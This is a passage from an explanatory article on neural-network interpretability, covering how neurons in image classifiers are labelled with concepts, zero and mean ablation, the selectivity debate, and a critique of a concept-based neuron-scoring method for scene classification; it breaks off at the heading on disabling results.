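# Disabling Neurons by Concept to Change a Model's Behaviour

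## Neurons, concepts and what disabling a neuron means

Disabling neurons by concept is a way to study, and sometimes change, a trained neural network. A researcher works out which nameable property of the input, such as beds or water, each neuron responds to, switches off neurons chosen on that basis, and measures how the network's answers change. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort photographs into classes such as bedroom or ski resort. With these networks, anyone can compare a neuron's supposed concept with the picture.

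### From activations to class scores

An image classifier is usually a convolutional network, a stack of layers that each hold a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights that slides across the layer's input and outputs one number at every position. The number is high where the input matches the filter's pattern and low or zero elsewhere. Together, these numbers form an activation map, which shows roughly where in the image the pattern occurs. In work on image networks, "neuron" or "unit" usually means one filter with its map, and "activation" means the map or a number taken from it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a VGG-16 scene classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions.

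The network still has to turn maps into an answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote out the arithmetic for networks with the simplest kind of ending. The network pools each map into a single number $F_k$ for neuron $k$, in effect the map's average. Each class $c$ has a learned weight $w_k^c$ for each neuron, and its score is the weighted sum

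$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Finally, the softmax converts each class's score $S_c$ into a probability by dividing $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose an invented network has two neurons and two classes. On one photograph, the bed neuron's pooled activation is 2 and the lamp neuron's is 1. The bed and lamp neurons have weights of 1.5 and 0.5 for "bedroom", and 0.5 and 1 for "hotel lobby". Bedroom therefore scores 3.5 and hotel lobby 2.0, and the softmax gives bedroom a probability of 82%. The bed neuron adds to both scores, and favours bedroom only because its weight for bedroom is larger.

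Many networks have more than one layer between their last feature maps and their class scores. VGG-16 has three, so no single weight shows a neuron's effect on a class score. This is why researchers are interested in disabling the neuron and observing how the output changes.

### How a neuron gets its concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard procedure for labelling neurons in *Network Dissection*. They assembled an image collection called Broden, in which human annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, with further labels for textures, colours and whole scenes. The procedure measures how well each neuron's activation map outlines each concept.

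It runs as follows. The researcher passes every image through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position. From all these values comes a threshold $T_k$, set so that the activation exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions. The researcher then enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels at or above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$, which can be laid over the annotators' mask $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, summed over the data set:

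$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels that lie in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels that lie in at least one.

Two small images show how IoU is calculated. In the first, the neuron's mask covers 60 pixels, the bed covers 200, and they share 50, so the union is 60 + 200 − 50 = 210. The second image has no bed, but the neuron's mask covers 40 pixels of a sofa, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 40. Over both images, the IoU for "bed" is 50/250, or 0.20. Lamps cover 30 pixels in the first image and 20 in the second, and share 5 pixels with the neuron's mask, all in the first image. The unions are 85 and 60, so the IoU for "lamp" is 5/145, or about 0.03. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04, and keep the concept with the highest IoU if several pass,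 so this neuron counts as a bed detector.

That bar looks low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the lack of justification for it. Scores are low partly because of the activation threshold. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.1 against a concept that covers 5% of them, even if the mask lies entirely within the concept. A neuron with a low score can also be a useful detector. In the 2020 work, which used a top-1% threshold and a segmentation model in place of the human outlines, one VGG-16 neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a simple cut-off on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

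In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked paid raters to judge labels for neurons whose meaning people had already agreed on. At the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons were a sensible place to look for concepts. When they replaced the 256 neurons of a layer with random mixtures of the same neurons, which loses no information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

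A label is still only the best match on a fixed list. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the whole procedure needs annotated images and can only return concepts that someone annotated. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe a neuron that Network Dissection labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When they allowed combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not", the best description included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and the IoU rose to 0.17. The neuron responded to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

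A label describes what occurs together with a neuron's activity, but not how the rest of the network uses that activity, a limitation noted by Mu and Andreas and in the 2023 critique. Finding out how the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

To disable, or ablate, a neuron is to fix its output at a constant for every input and leave all other weights as trained. In zero ablation, the constant is 0. In mean ablation, it is the neuron's average output over a reference set of images. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use mean ablation in *Neuron Shapley*, although they call it "zeroing out" filters. They chose the mean because it blocks the information a filter carries but preserves the layer's average signal, which a zero would change.

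Zero ablation can make a neuron look essential to a model's answer when mean ablation does not. In the invented network above, zero ablation of the bed neuron leaves bedroom with a score of 0.5 and hotel lobby with 1.0. Bedroom drops from 82% to 38%, and the network's answer changes to hotel lobby. If the bed neuron's average over the reference images is 0.8, mean ablation gives bedroom 1.7 and hotel lobby 1.4. Bedroom then gets 57% and remains the answer.

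*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage. The first is deletion, in which the network loses information about the particular input, and only this damage measures what the neuron contributed. The second is spoofing, in which the inserted constant acts as false information, so the later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

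To see how large the second effect is, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage. They used GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. They tested attention heads and whole blocks, which are larger than neurons. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. These results suggest that most of the damage measured by zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

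Researchers tend to regard mean ablation as gentler than zero ablation in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the intuition: all components read from and write to one shared stream, so suddenly setting an irrelevant component to zero can disturb relevant ones in later layers. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the reverse in their image classifiers, where fixing a unit at its mean hurt performance more than fixing it at zero. This may be because their networks turned every negative activation into zero, which made zero an ordinary value for later layers to receive, but that is a guess.

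The size of the gap also depends on whether the test removes components or keeps only those components and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared replacement values on the same components of language models in both tests. The choice of value changed the result by seven points when the components were removed, and by thirty when only they were kept. In the second test, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and 3% with values taken from a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs its main experiments under both zero and mean ablation, which is a sensible precaution because an accuracy change after ablation means little unless one knows which replacement value produced it.

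The network is not retrained after the ablation. Engineers who shrink networks routinely delete neurons and then retrain to recover accuracy, but retraining here would measure how well a network could learn to manage without the neuron. Li and Janson state that the aim is to interpret this model, so only the component's value may change. Ghorbani and Zou add a practical reason, which is that their method evaluates a great many subsets of a network's 17,216 filters, and even a brief retraining for each subset would take too much computation. Skipping retraining also means that a model can be repaired this way without the original training data.

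### Class accuracy and overall accuracy

Performance after ablation can be measured by class accuracy, the share of correct answers on images of one class, or by overall accuracy, the share on all images. Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in a single class. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*.

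A classifier with ten classes might correctly label 80 of 100 test images in each class. If disabling its bed neuron cut the number of correctly labelled bedrooms from 80 to 30 and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by a tenth as much, from 80% to 75%. But the network would also answer "bedroom" less often, so it would correctly label some images from other classes that it used to mistake for bedrooms, perhaps 5 more in each of the other nine classes.

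| Class | Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Each of the other nine | 100 | 80 | 85 |
| All ten together | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 795 (79.5%) |

Half a point overall, and the network can no longer recognise most bedrooms.

Real scene classifiers often have 365 classes, so a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues found that disabling one bed-selective neuron lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4% but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. They measured this on images held out from training, which is the right test because a network may have memorised its training images.

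"Class accuracy" can refer to different measurements. Bau and colleagues (2020) tested each class as a two-way choice against all the others, with the two sides balanced so that guessing scores 50%. Their network scored 81.4% for ski resorts on that test. On the ordinary 365-way test, where guessing scores 0.27%, it scored 53.3% over all classes. Drops in accuracy on the two tests are therefore not comparable.

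### Positive is not the same as helpful

There are now two quite different things to say about a neuron, and the whole subject turns on keeping them apart.

*Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (Guan, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron positive for a class if most of its concepts are among the class's core concepts, the things taken to make up such a scene, and negative if most are not. For example, a neuron associated with beds is positive for bedrooms and negative for kitchens. The score used to sort the neurons does not measure the effect of disabling one.

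A neuron can also be described by its effect. It is helpful if its presence raises measured performance and harmful if its presence lowers it. One can establish this by ablation without knowing what the neuron responds to. The result depends on the measure, since a neuron may improve performance on bedrooms but lower overall performance.

Positive neurons may often help and negative ones may often harm, but this isn't always so. A bed neuron that also responds to sofas could make the network classify living rooms as bedrooms, in which case it is positive for bedrooms but harmful overall. A water neuron is negative for bedrooms, yet it prevents mistakes if its activity lowers the bedroom score on photographs of bathrooms. Whether the labels match the effects has to be tested by experiment on each network.

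Mu and Andreas measured how accurate a model was on the inputs that activated each neuron, and compared this with how well a concept label fitted the neuron. In a scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons whose labels fitted better (a correlation of 0.31). In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy tended to be lower for such neurons (−0.60). Many neurons in the language model responded to crude cues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence. These results are correlations, without any ablation, and they concern how well a label fits rather than whether the concept belongs to the class. Still, they show that we can't assume a neuron with a clear meaning helps the model perform well.

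People who want to change a model by removing parts of it therefore disagree about which parts to remove. Guan and colleagues choose neurons by concept. Ghorbani and Zou choose them by measured effect and look at the concepts afterwards, if at all. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, think neurons are the wrong thing to remove because so many are polysemantic, so they ablate sparse autoencoder features instead. These are finer units than neurons, and each is a direction in a layer's activations that a second trained network picks out. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. The same layer can still contain some neurons that respond to only one concept.

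## The case that a neuron's concept predicts what is lost without it

Choosing which neurons to disable by concept makes sense only if the concept predicts what the network will lose. Disabling a neuron labelled "bed", for example, should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms but not ski resorts. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments on image classifiers between 2018 and 2020, which began as a response to a paper that seemed to show the opposite.

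### The dispute over selective neurons

In March 2018, Morcos and colleagues asked whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They did not use concept labels. They scored each neuron by its class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active for only one class scores 1.

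Morcos and colleagues then disabled neurons one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so disabling the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, disabling selective neurons again did no more harm than disabling others. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons may mislead people about how networks work. They also warned that they had not measured selectivity for features, such as wheels or beds, and that the result might not apply to it.

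Zhou and colleagues replied in June 2018 that accuracy averaged over all classes is the wrong measure. They tested AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Disabling the bed neuron barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Disabling a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when disabled, but disabling any single neuron lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

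So the two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that removing more selective neurons does less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it does more damage to the class that suffers most. Removing a selective neuron affects a few classes, so the effect is easy to miss in the overall average.

When a neuron is removed, the worst-hit of 365 classes will show some drop in accuracy by luck alone, since Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class and each image counts for half a percentage point. As a control, they rotated the layer's activations into a new set of directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons. They set one direction to zero and rotated the result back, so that the later layers received their usual kind of input minus that direction. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when a real neuron was removed,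 and luck would not explain that difference.

A few classes gained slightly from each removal. Zhou and colleagues looked at which ones they were, found them neither meaningful nor related to the neuron's concept, and left them out of their figures. I would not pass over this as quickly as they did, if

 the aim were to improve a model: the neurons' concepts pointed to the losses and gave no hint of the gains.

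Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons in groups. For each class, they disabled the neuron whose absence hurt that class most, then searched for the next most damaging one with the first already gone, and so on. Averaged over classes, removing the first 5 neurons lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the first 10 lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of neurons made a negligible difference. The drops may be somewhat inflated, since they appear to have chosen the neurons and measured the damage on the same images. The results show that a few neurons carry much of what the network uses to recognise a class, but the search did not use the neurons' concept labels, so a label might still be a poor way to find them.

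In another experiment, they tested whether a neuron's concepts predict which class suffers most without it. They trained five copies of the network from different random starting points and scored how well each neuron matched each of 1,198 concepts. They then fitted a simple statistical model to the scores from three of the networks and tested it on neurons from the other two, where it identified the worst-hit class 38.7% of the time. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, though this comparison overstates the model's success if some classes are the worst hit far more often than others. Predictions from the neuron's selectivity for each class did no better, at 38.1%. A neuron's concepts therefore help predict what is lost without it, but the model was still wrong more often than not, and it used the whole list of scores, whereas a label keeps only the best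 match.

Morcos returned to the question with a different method. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation only tests a network whose training assumed that the neuron would be there. It can also miss a property that matters, because if two neurons do the same job, removing either one changes little. They intervened in training instead, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

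$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The term $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's neurons, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Discouraging selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%. Another network lost no accuracy when its selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it was cut almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

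Meta AI (2020), where both worked, compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which correlates with the car's speed but does not propel it. The comparison fits the question of what networks need to learn, but it fits ablation less well. A network that has learned a bed neuron does worse on youth hostels without it, even if another network might have learned something else instead. However, how much a single neuron matters does depend on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the last convolutional layer's neurons at each training step, removing a single neuron did much less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer neurons matched a concept.

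### Ski resorts without snow neurons

The 2020 experiments by Bau and colleagues extend this work to larger groups of neurons in a different network. They are not an independent check, as the two papers share three authors. For each of the 365 classes, the team ranked the 512 neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on that class fell when they disabled each neuron alone. The four most important neurons for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then disabled neurons together:

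| Neurons disabled | Ski resort against all other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

With 20 of its 512 neurons disabled, the network could barely distinguish ski resorts from anything else, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. The last row shows the reverse test, which kept only the 20 most important neurons. The network still recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before, but it could recognise almost nothing else. Averaged over all 365 classes, disabling each class's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while disabling the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

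Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones. This matters because a neuron can rank highly by luck. Suppose none of the 512 neurons had any effect on ski resorts, but each removal moved the measured accuracy up or down at random, typically by about a point. The top 20 neurons would then show an average drop of about two points each, and they would still look important if measured again on the same images. The drop would vanish on held-out images, which is where Bau and colleagues measured the fall to 53.5%.

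Here too, the team chose neurons by their effect and read the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains fit a ski resort, but someone who already knows the class can make sense of many lists of concepts. A comparison across all classes gives more systematic support. Neurons that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to match their concepts more closely than neurons that mattered to one class or none.

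Bau and colleagues also made changes to photographs, too small to see, that caused the classifier to give a wrong answer. When they made it classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activation fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons and rose in the neurons for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the neurons whose activation changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important to the old class or the new one. This supports the case because the alterations were designed to change the answer, without reference to concepts.

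### Choosing the neurons by what they respond to

The better test of whether labels can guide what to remove is to choose neurons by label and then look at the effect. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. They disabled the 20 neurons that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% while the buildings stayed.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a newer experiment with a tighter control. Its model fills in a number puzzle, and some of the model's neurons correspond to placing a digit in a particular cell where only one digit still fits. The researchers took 1,000 positions with two such cells and mean-ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59 and its raw score fell by 11.4, while the raw score for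 the other cell's digit rose by 0.66. Both cells were on the same board in the same run, so a general disturbance would have lowered both scores. However, unlike photographs, a puzzle has a short and exact list of things for a neuron to represent.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audio model. Disabling 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions, while disabling random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. But the same kind of removal raised accuracy on country and pop music.

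Other recent results go against the pattern. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds that in the late layers of an image transformer, the features most active for a class still identify it well but come to push the model's answer away from it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes neurons that track speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, in a model that reconstructs pictures. Restoring their activations did not improve the reconstruction. A neuron's response to a concept is thus a reason to expect a particular effect, but researchers still have to test for that effect by experiment.

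### Clear labels and wrong answers

A neuron can make a model less accurate even when its label correctly identifies what it contributes. This probably explains why Mu and Andreas found in 2020 that better-fitting labels were correlated with higher accuracy in their scene classifier but lower accuracy in their language model.

Mu and Andreas attribute this to the concepts available for the labels. For photographs, people had annotated things that help to identify a scene, so a neuron that matches an annotation is probably detecting something useful. For sentences, the available concepts were individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. These are too simple to determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that closely fits one of them is likely to be following a shortcut that happened to work in the training data. Consistent with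 this, the negative correlation was stronger when Mu and Andreas allowed only short, simple descriptions.

Mu and Andreas then used the labels to make the models fail. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the second sentence of a pair and favoured the answer "contradiction". In the original pair, the first sentence said that three women prepare a meal and the second said that the ladies are cooking. They changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor rules out, and the model answered "contradiction". In the scene classifier, a neuron for water that is not blue supported the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto".

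These predictions from labels succeeded, but editing an input changes the activations of many neurons at once. The blue water also fooled other networks, which suggests that many models learn the same association from the same training data. But pasting an igloo into a corridor produced the answer "clean room" only in the network whose neuron was used to devise the edit.

### What else activates a labelled neuron

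A label can be true of a neuron and still leave out most of what activates it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of deciding that a neuron detects an object. One popular method uses only the 60 images that activate the neuron most. If 50 of them show lamps, the neuron counts as a lamp detector, even if it misses most other lamps and responds to many other things. Gale and colleagues also examined neurons that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors, and found that they missed many examples and gave many false alarms. They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors.

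Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often neurons activate on images that lack their labelled concept. Their labels came from concept induction, which uses logical reasoning to search a hierarchy of about two million classes for one that fits a neuron's behaviour. The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, was active on 95.5% of images that showed one and 85.0% of images that did not. Its activity on images without one was mostly weak, exceeding 60% of the neuron's maximum on only 2.9% of them.

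Requiring several neurons with related labels to be active together cut the false alarms, at the price of some misses:

| Neurons that must all be active | Images of skyscrapers | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Dalal and colleagues misinterpret these rates. Their buffet neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they take this to mean that at most about 12.4% of its detections are mistaken. But the share that are mistaken depends on how common buffets are. If 10 photographs in 1,000 show a buffet and the neuron detects them all, it will also respond to about 123 of the other 990, so roughly 92% of its detections will be wrong. The rate also varied between image collections, rising to 25.8% on a second one, although for many other labels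 it fell.

Because of the false alarms, disabling the central-reservation neuron also alters how the network processes most photographs without roads. The neuron's activity on those photographs is mostly weak, so the changes may usually be too small to affect an answer. That would fit the pattern in the scene classifiers, where a few related classes had large losses and others had small, scattered changes, though nobody in these studies traced the small changes to the false alarms.

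Another way to test a label is to change the picture. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to erase only the labelled object from a scene, then compares the neuron's activation before and after. This can show that the object activates the neuron, but not that the neuron affects the model's answer.

### Groups of neurons

If single neurons are imprecise and overlap in what they do, it may be better to label and disable them in groups. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) look for core concept neurons, the neurons in one layer that most influence what a chosen neuron in the next layer responds to. The term is unrelated to the core concepts of a scene that Guan and colleagues use.

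To find them, Cao and colleagues cut images into patches and collect the 50 patches that most activate the chosen neuron $a$. Call this set $V_a$. After disabling a set $S$ of neurons in the layer below, they collect the top 50 again, which gives $V_a^{\bar S}$. The core concept neurons are the set, of at most $\tau$ neurons, that leaves the fewest patches in common:

$$\mathbb{S}_a = \underset{|S| \le \tau}{\arg\min}\; \left|V_a^{\bar S} \cap V_a\right|$$

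If only 12 of the 50 patches remain after the removal, $a$ depended heavily on the neurons in $S$. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method ranks neurons by integrated gradients, a score for how strongly $a$ responds as an earlier neuron's output grows from zero to its actual value. It keeps the top $\tau$, usually 16, and repeats this layer by layer from the output for a class back towards the input. It then groups neurons that respond to similar patches.

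Cao and colleagues tested the selection on 50 random ImageNet classes in two networks, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Disabling the core concept neurons lowered accuracy more than disabling the same number of random ones. The gap was widest in one late layer of GoogLeNet, where accuracy fell almost to zero without the core neurons and barely changed without the random ones. Keeping only the core neurons preserved far more accuracy than keeping random ones, although the results were unstable when the groups had only 4 or 8 neurons per target. As in the ski-resort experiment, these neurons were bound to have some effect, because the method selects them for their influence.

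Their study of the class "bee" tests the concepts more directly. An earlier analysis of image captions had suggested that ResNet50 associates flower petals with this class. Cao and colleagues found three groups of neurons that contribute to it, which responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Many images that the network wrongly classified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. Disabling these two groups changed the network's answer from "bee" to another class, while disabling random neurons made a negligible difference.

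They then disabled each group and looked for the images whose bee score fell most. If the petal group carries information about petals, the images most affected by disabling it should contain petals, and they did. The same held for the other groups. These are examples from one class, judged by eye, but they test whether a group's concept predicts which images the network will treat differently without those neurons, and removal by concept depends on that prediction.

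## Sorting neurons by the core concepts of a scene

Most of the experiments described so far chose neurons by their effect on accuracy and looked at the concepts afterwards. Guan and colleagues instead start by deciding which things belong in a scene. They then sort a classifier's neurons by whether they respond to those things, disable some of them, and measure accuracy. They report that accuracy falls when they disable neurons that fit the scene and rises when they disable those that do not. The rise is more surprising, because it would mean that someone can improve a trained network by removing neurons whose concepts look out of place.

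The main network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the examples come from the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. The images come from two collections. ADE20k has 22,210 photographs annotated pixel by pixel with 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts and colours. Opensurfaces has 25,329 consumer photographs annotated mainly with surface properties, such as material and colour.

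### Which concepts make up a scene

Guan and colleagues combine annotated photographs with ConceptNet, a knowledge graph (a large web of everyday concepts joined by relations). Annotated photographs of bedrooms show whatever happened to be in the room, such as an occasional fridge. ConceptNet lists things people associate with bedrooms, some of which no annotator marked.

The broader of their two lists is the set of scoping core concepts. For a scene $y$, it contains every concept that ConceptNet relates to the scene, $RC(y)$, and that also appears in the annotations of the scene's images, $C_y$:

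$$\mathrm{SCC}(y) = RC(y) \cap C_y$$

As core concepts of a bedroom, they give bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp.

The narrower list, the identifier core concepts, is meant to distinguish one scene from another. Its candidates are the scoping core concepts plus two of the scene's most common annotated concepts, whether or not ConceptNet relates those two to the scene. A candidate stays on the list if it appears in at least $p$ per cent of the scene's images. All scenes share the same $p$, which is the highest percentage at which no two scenes have identical lists.

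Suppose a collection has three scenes, and these invented figures give the share of each scene's images that contain each candidate:

| Concept | Bedroom | Hotel room | Living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Bed | 95% | 96% | 0% |
| Floor | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| Sofa | 10% | 15% | 90% |

With $p$ at 90%, bedrooms and hotel rooms both have the list "wall, bed", so $p$ must come down. At 85%, "floor" joins the list for bedrooms but not for hotel rooms. All three lists now differ, and the bedroom's identifier core concepts are wall, bed and floor.

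Guan and colleagues describe these concepts as uniquely suited to a scene, such as bed and nightstand for bedrooms. Their definition is weaker, because it only makes each list unique as a whole, and walls and floors can stay on many lists. The most similar pair of scenes also determines $p$ for all the others. In the example, "floor" is on the living room's list because bedrooms resemble hotel rooms.

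### From concepts to a score

Network Dissection gives a neuron one label for a whole image collection. Guan and colleagues want to know what a neuron responded to in a particular photograph, so they calculate the IoU separately for each image and let a neuron have several concepts at once. To decide which overlaps count, they find each neuron's highest IoU with any concept in the image and use the lowest of these scores as the cut-off, which they call the MinMax threshold.

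In an example with three neurons and one photograph, the first neuron's best match is the bed, with an IoU of 0.30, the second's is the lamp, with 0.12, and the third's is the curtain, with 0.04. The threshold is therefore 0.04. If the first neuron also overlaps the nightstand with an IoU of 0.09 and the wall with 0.02, it keeps "bed" and "nightstand" but loses "wall".

With 512 neurons, the weakest of the best matches will usually be very weak, so the threshold excludes little. The results Guan and colleagues report fit this. On correctly classified images, the concepts that passed the threshold covered an average of 49.6% of the scene's identifier core concepts, compared with 53.7% when they counted every overlap, however small, and 26.3% when they counted only each neuron's best match. A neuron sorted this way may be assigned several concepts that its map barely overlaps.

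The contribution score then compares a neuron's concepts with the core concepts. For neuron $t$ and scene $y$, it adds up the following difference over all images of the scene that the network classified correctly, a set written $D_y^T$:

$$\text{Score}(t) = \sum_{x \in D_y^T} \big(P(x) - N(x)\big)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the number of the neuron's concepts in image $x$ that are core concepts of the scene, and $N(x)$ is the number that are not. The highest-scoring neurons are the most positive for the scene, and the lowest-scoring are the most negative.

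The next table works this out for two invented neurons on three correctly classified bedrooms, using the seven core concepts listed above.

| Photograph | Neuron A | A's score | Neuron B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bed, nightstand, cushion | 2 − 1 = 1 | painting, book | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 2 | bed, lamp | 2 − 0 = 2 | book, wall | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | bed, wall, curtain | 2 − 1 = 1 | plant, curtain, floor | 1 − 2 = −1 |
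| Total | | 4 | | −3 |

Neuron A is positive for bedrooms and neuron B is negative, but these results depend heavily on the length of the core list. If the list contained only "bed" and "nightstand", neuron A would score 1, 0 and −1 on the three photographs, for a total of 0. It would no longer count as positive, even though it responds to the bed every time, because lamps and walls would now lower its score. Neuron B would fall to −7. A short list lowers most neurons' scores, so a neuron can be classed as negative mainly because it is active on many things.

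A similar problem arises when two annotations mean nearly the same thing. A neuron that responds to chairs may match both "armchair" and "chair". If only "armchair" is on the core list, the two matches cancel out. Guan and colleagues address this with a method they call concept filtering. They use ConceptNet to place concepts in a space where related ones lie close together, group neighbouring concepts, and choose one to represent each group. They do not state whether they filtered concepts this way before the disabling experiments.

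They report that merging makes the neurons' labels fit better. The best setting, which used 168 groups, raised IoU by 26.3% on average. The abstract gives the gain as over 23 percentage points, but the formula in the paper calculates a relative change. Mu and Andreas found an average IoU of 0.059 for single-concept labels in the same layer of a ResNet-18, and a 26.3% gain would bring that to about 0.075. Merging can also raise the IoU without helping anyone understand the neuron, since a broader concept covers more of whatever the neuron responds to.

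The score ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so a close match with a bed and a slight overlap with a painting each count as one concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that single neurons in several language models encode multiple concepts, and that the activation sizes for each concept follow a distinct, roughly bell-shaped distribution. If scene classifiers behave similarly, counting concepts discards information that could separate a neuron's main concept from its minor ones.

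The score also ignores what the network does with the neuron's output, despite being called a contribution score. In ResNet-18, each class score is a weighted sum of the pooled activations of the last convolutional layer, so a neuron's contribution to the bedroom score is exactly its pooled activation multiplied by its weight for "bedroom". Mu and Andreas used such weights to work out which answer a neuron supports. The score of Guan and colleagues leaves them out, so a neuron that overlaps paintings in every bedroom counts as negative even if it has a large positive weight for "bedroom".

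That case may be common. A neuron that stays inactive on bedrooms matches no concepts and scores about zero. The most negative neurons for bedrooms are regularly active when the network correctly recognises a bedroom, but they respond to curtains, paintings or cushions. These neurons may help the network recognise bedrooms, because curtains and paintings are evidence of a bedroom even when ConceptNet does not list them.

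### What happened when they disabled the neurons

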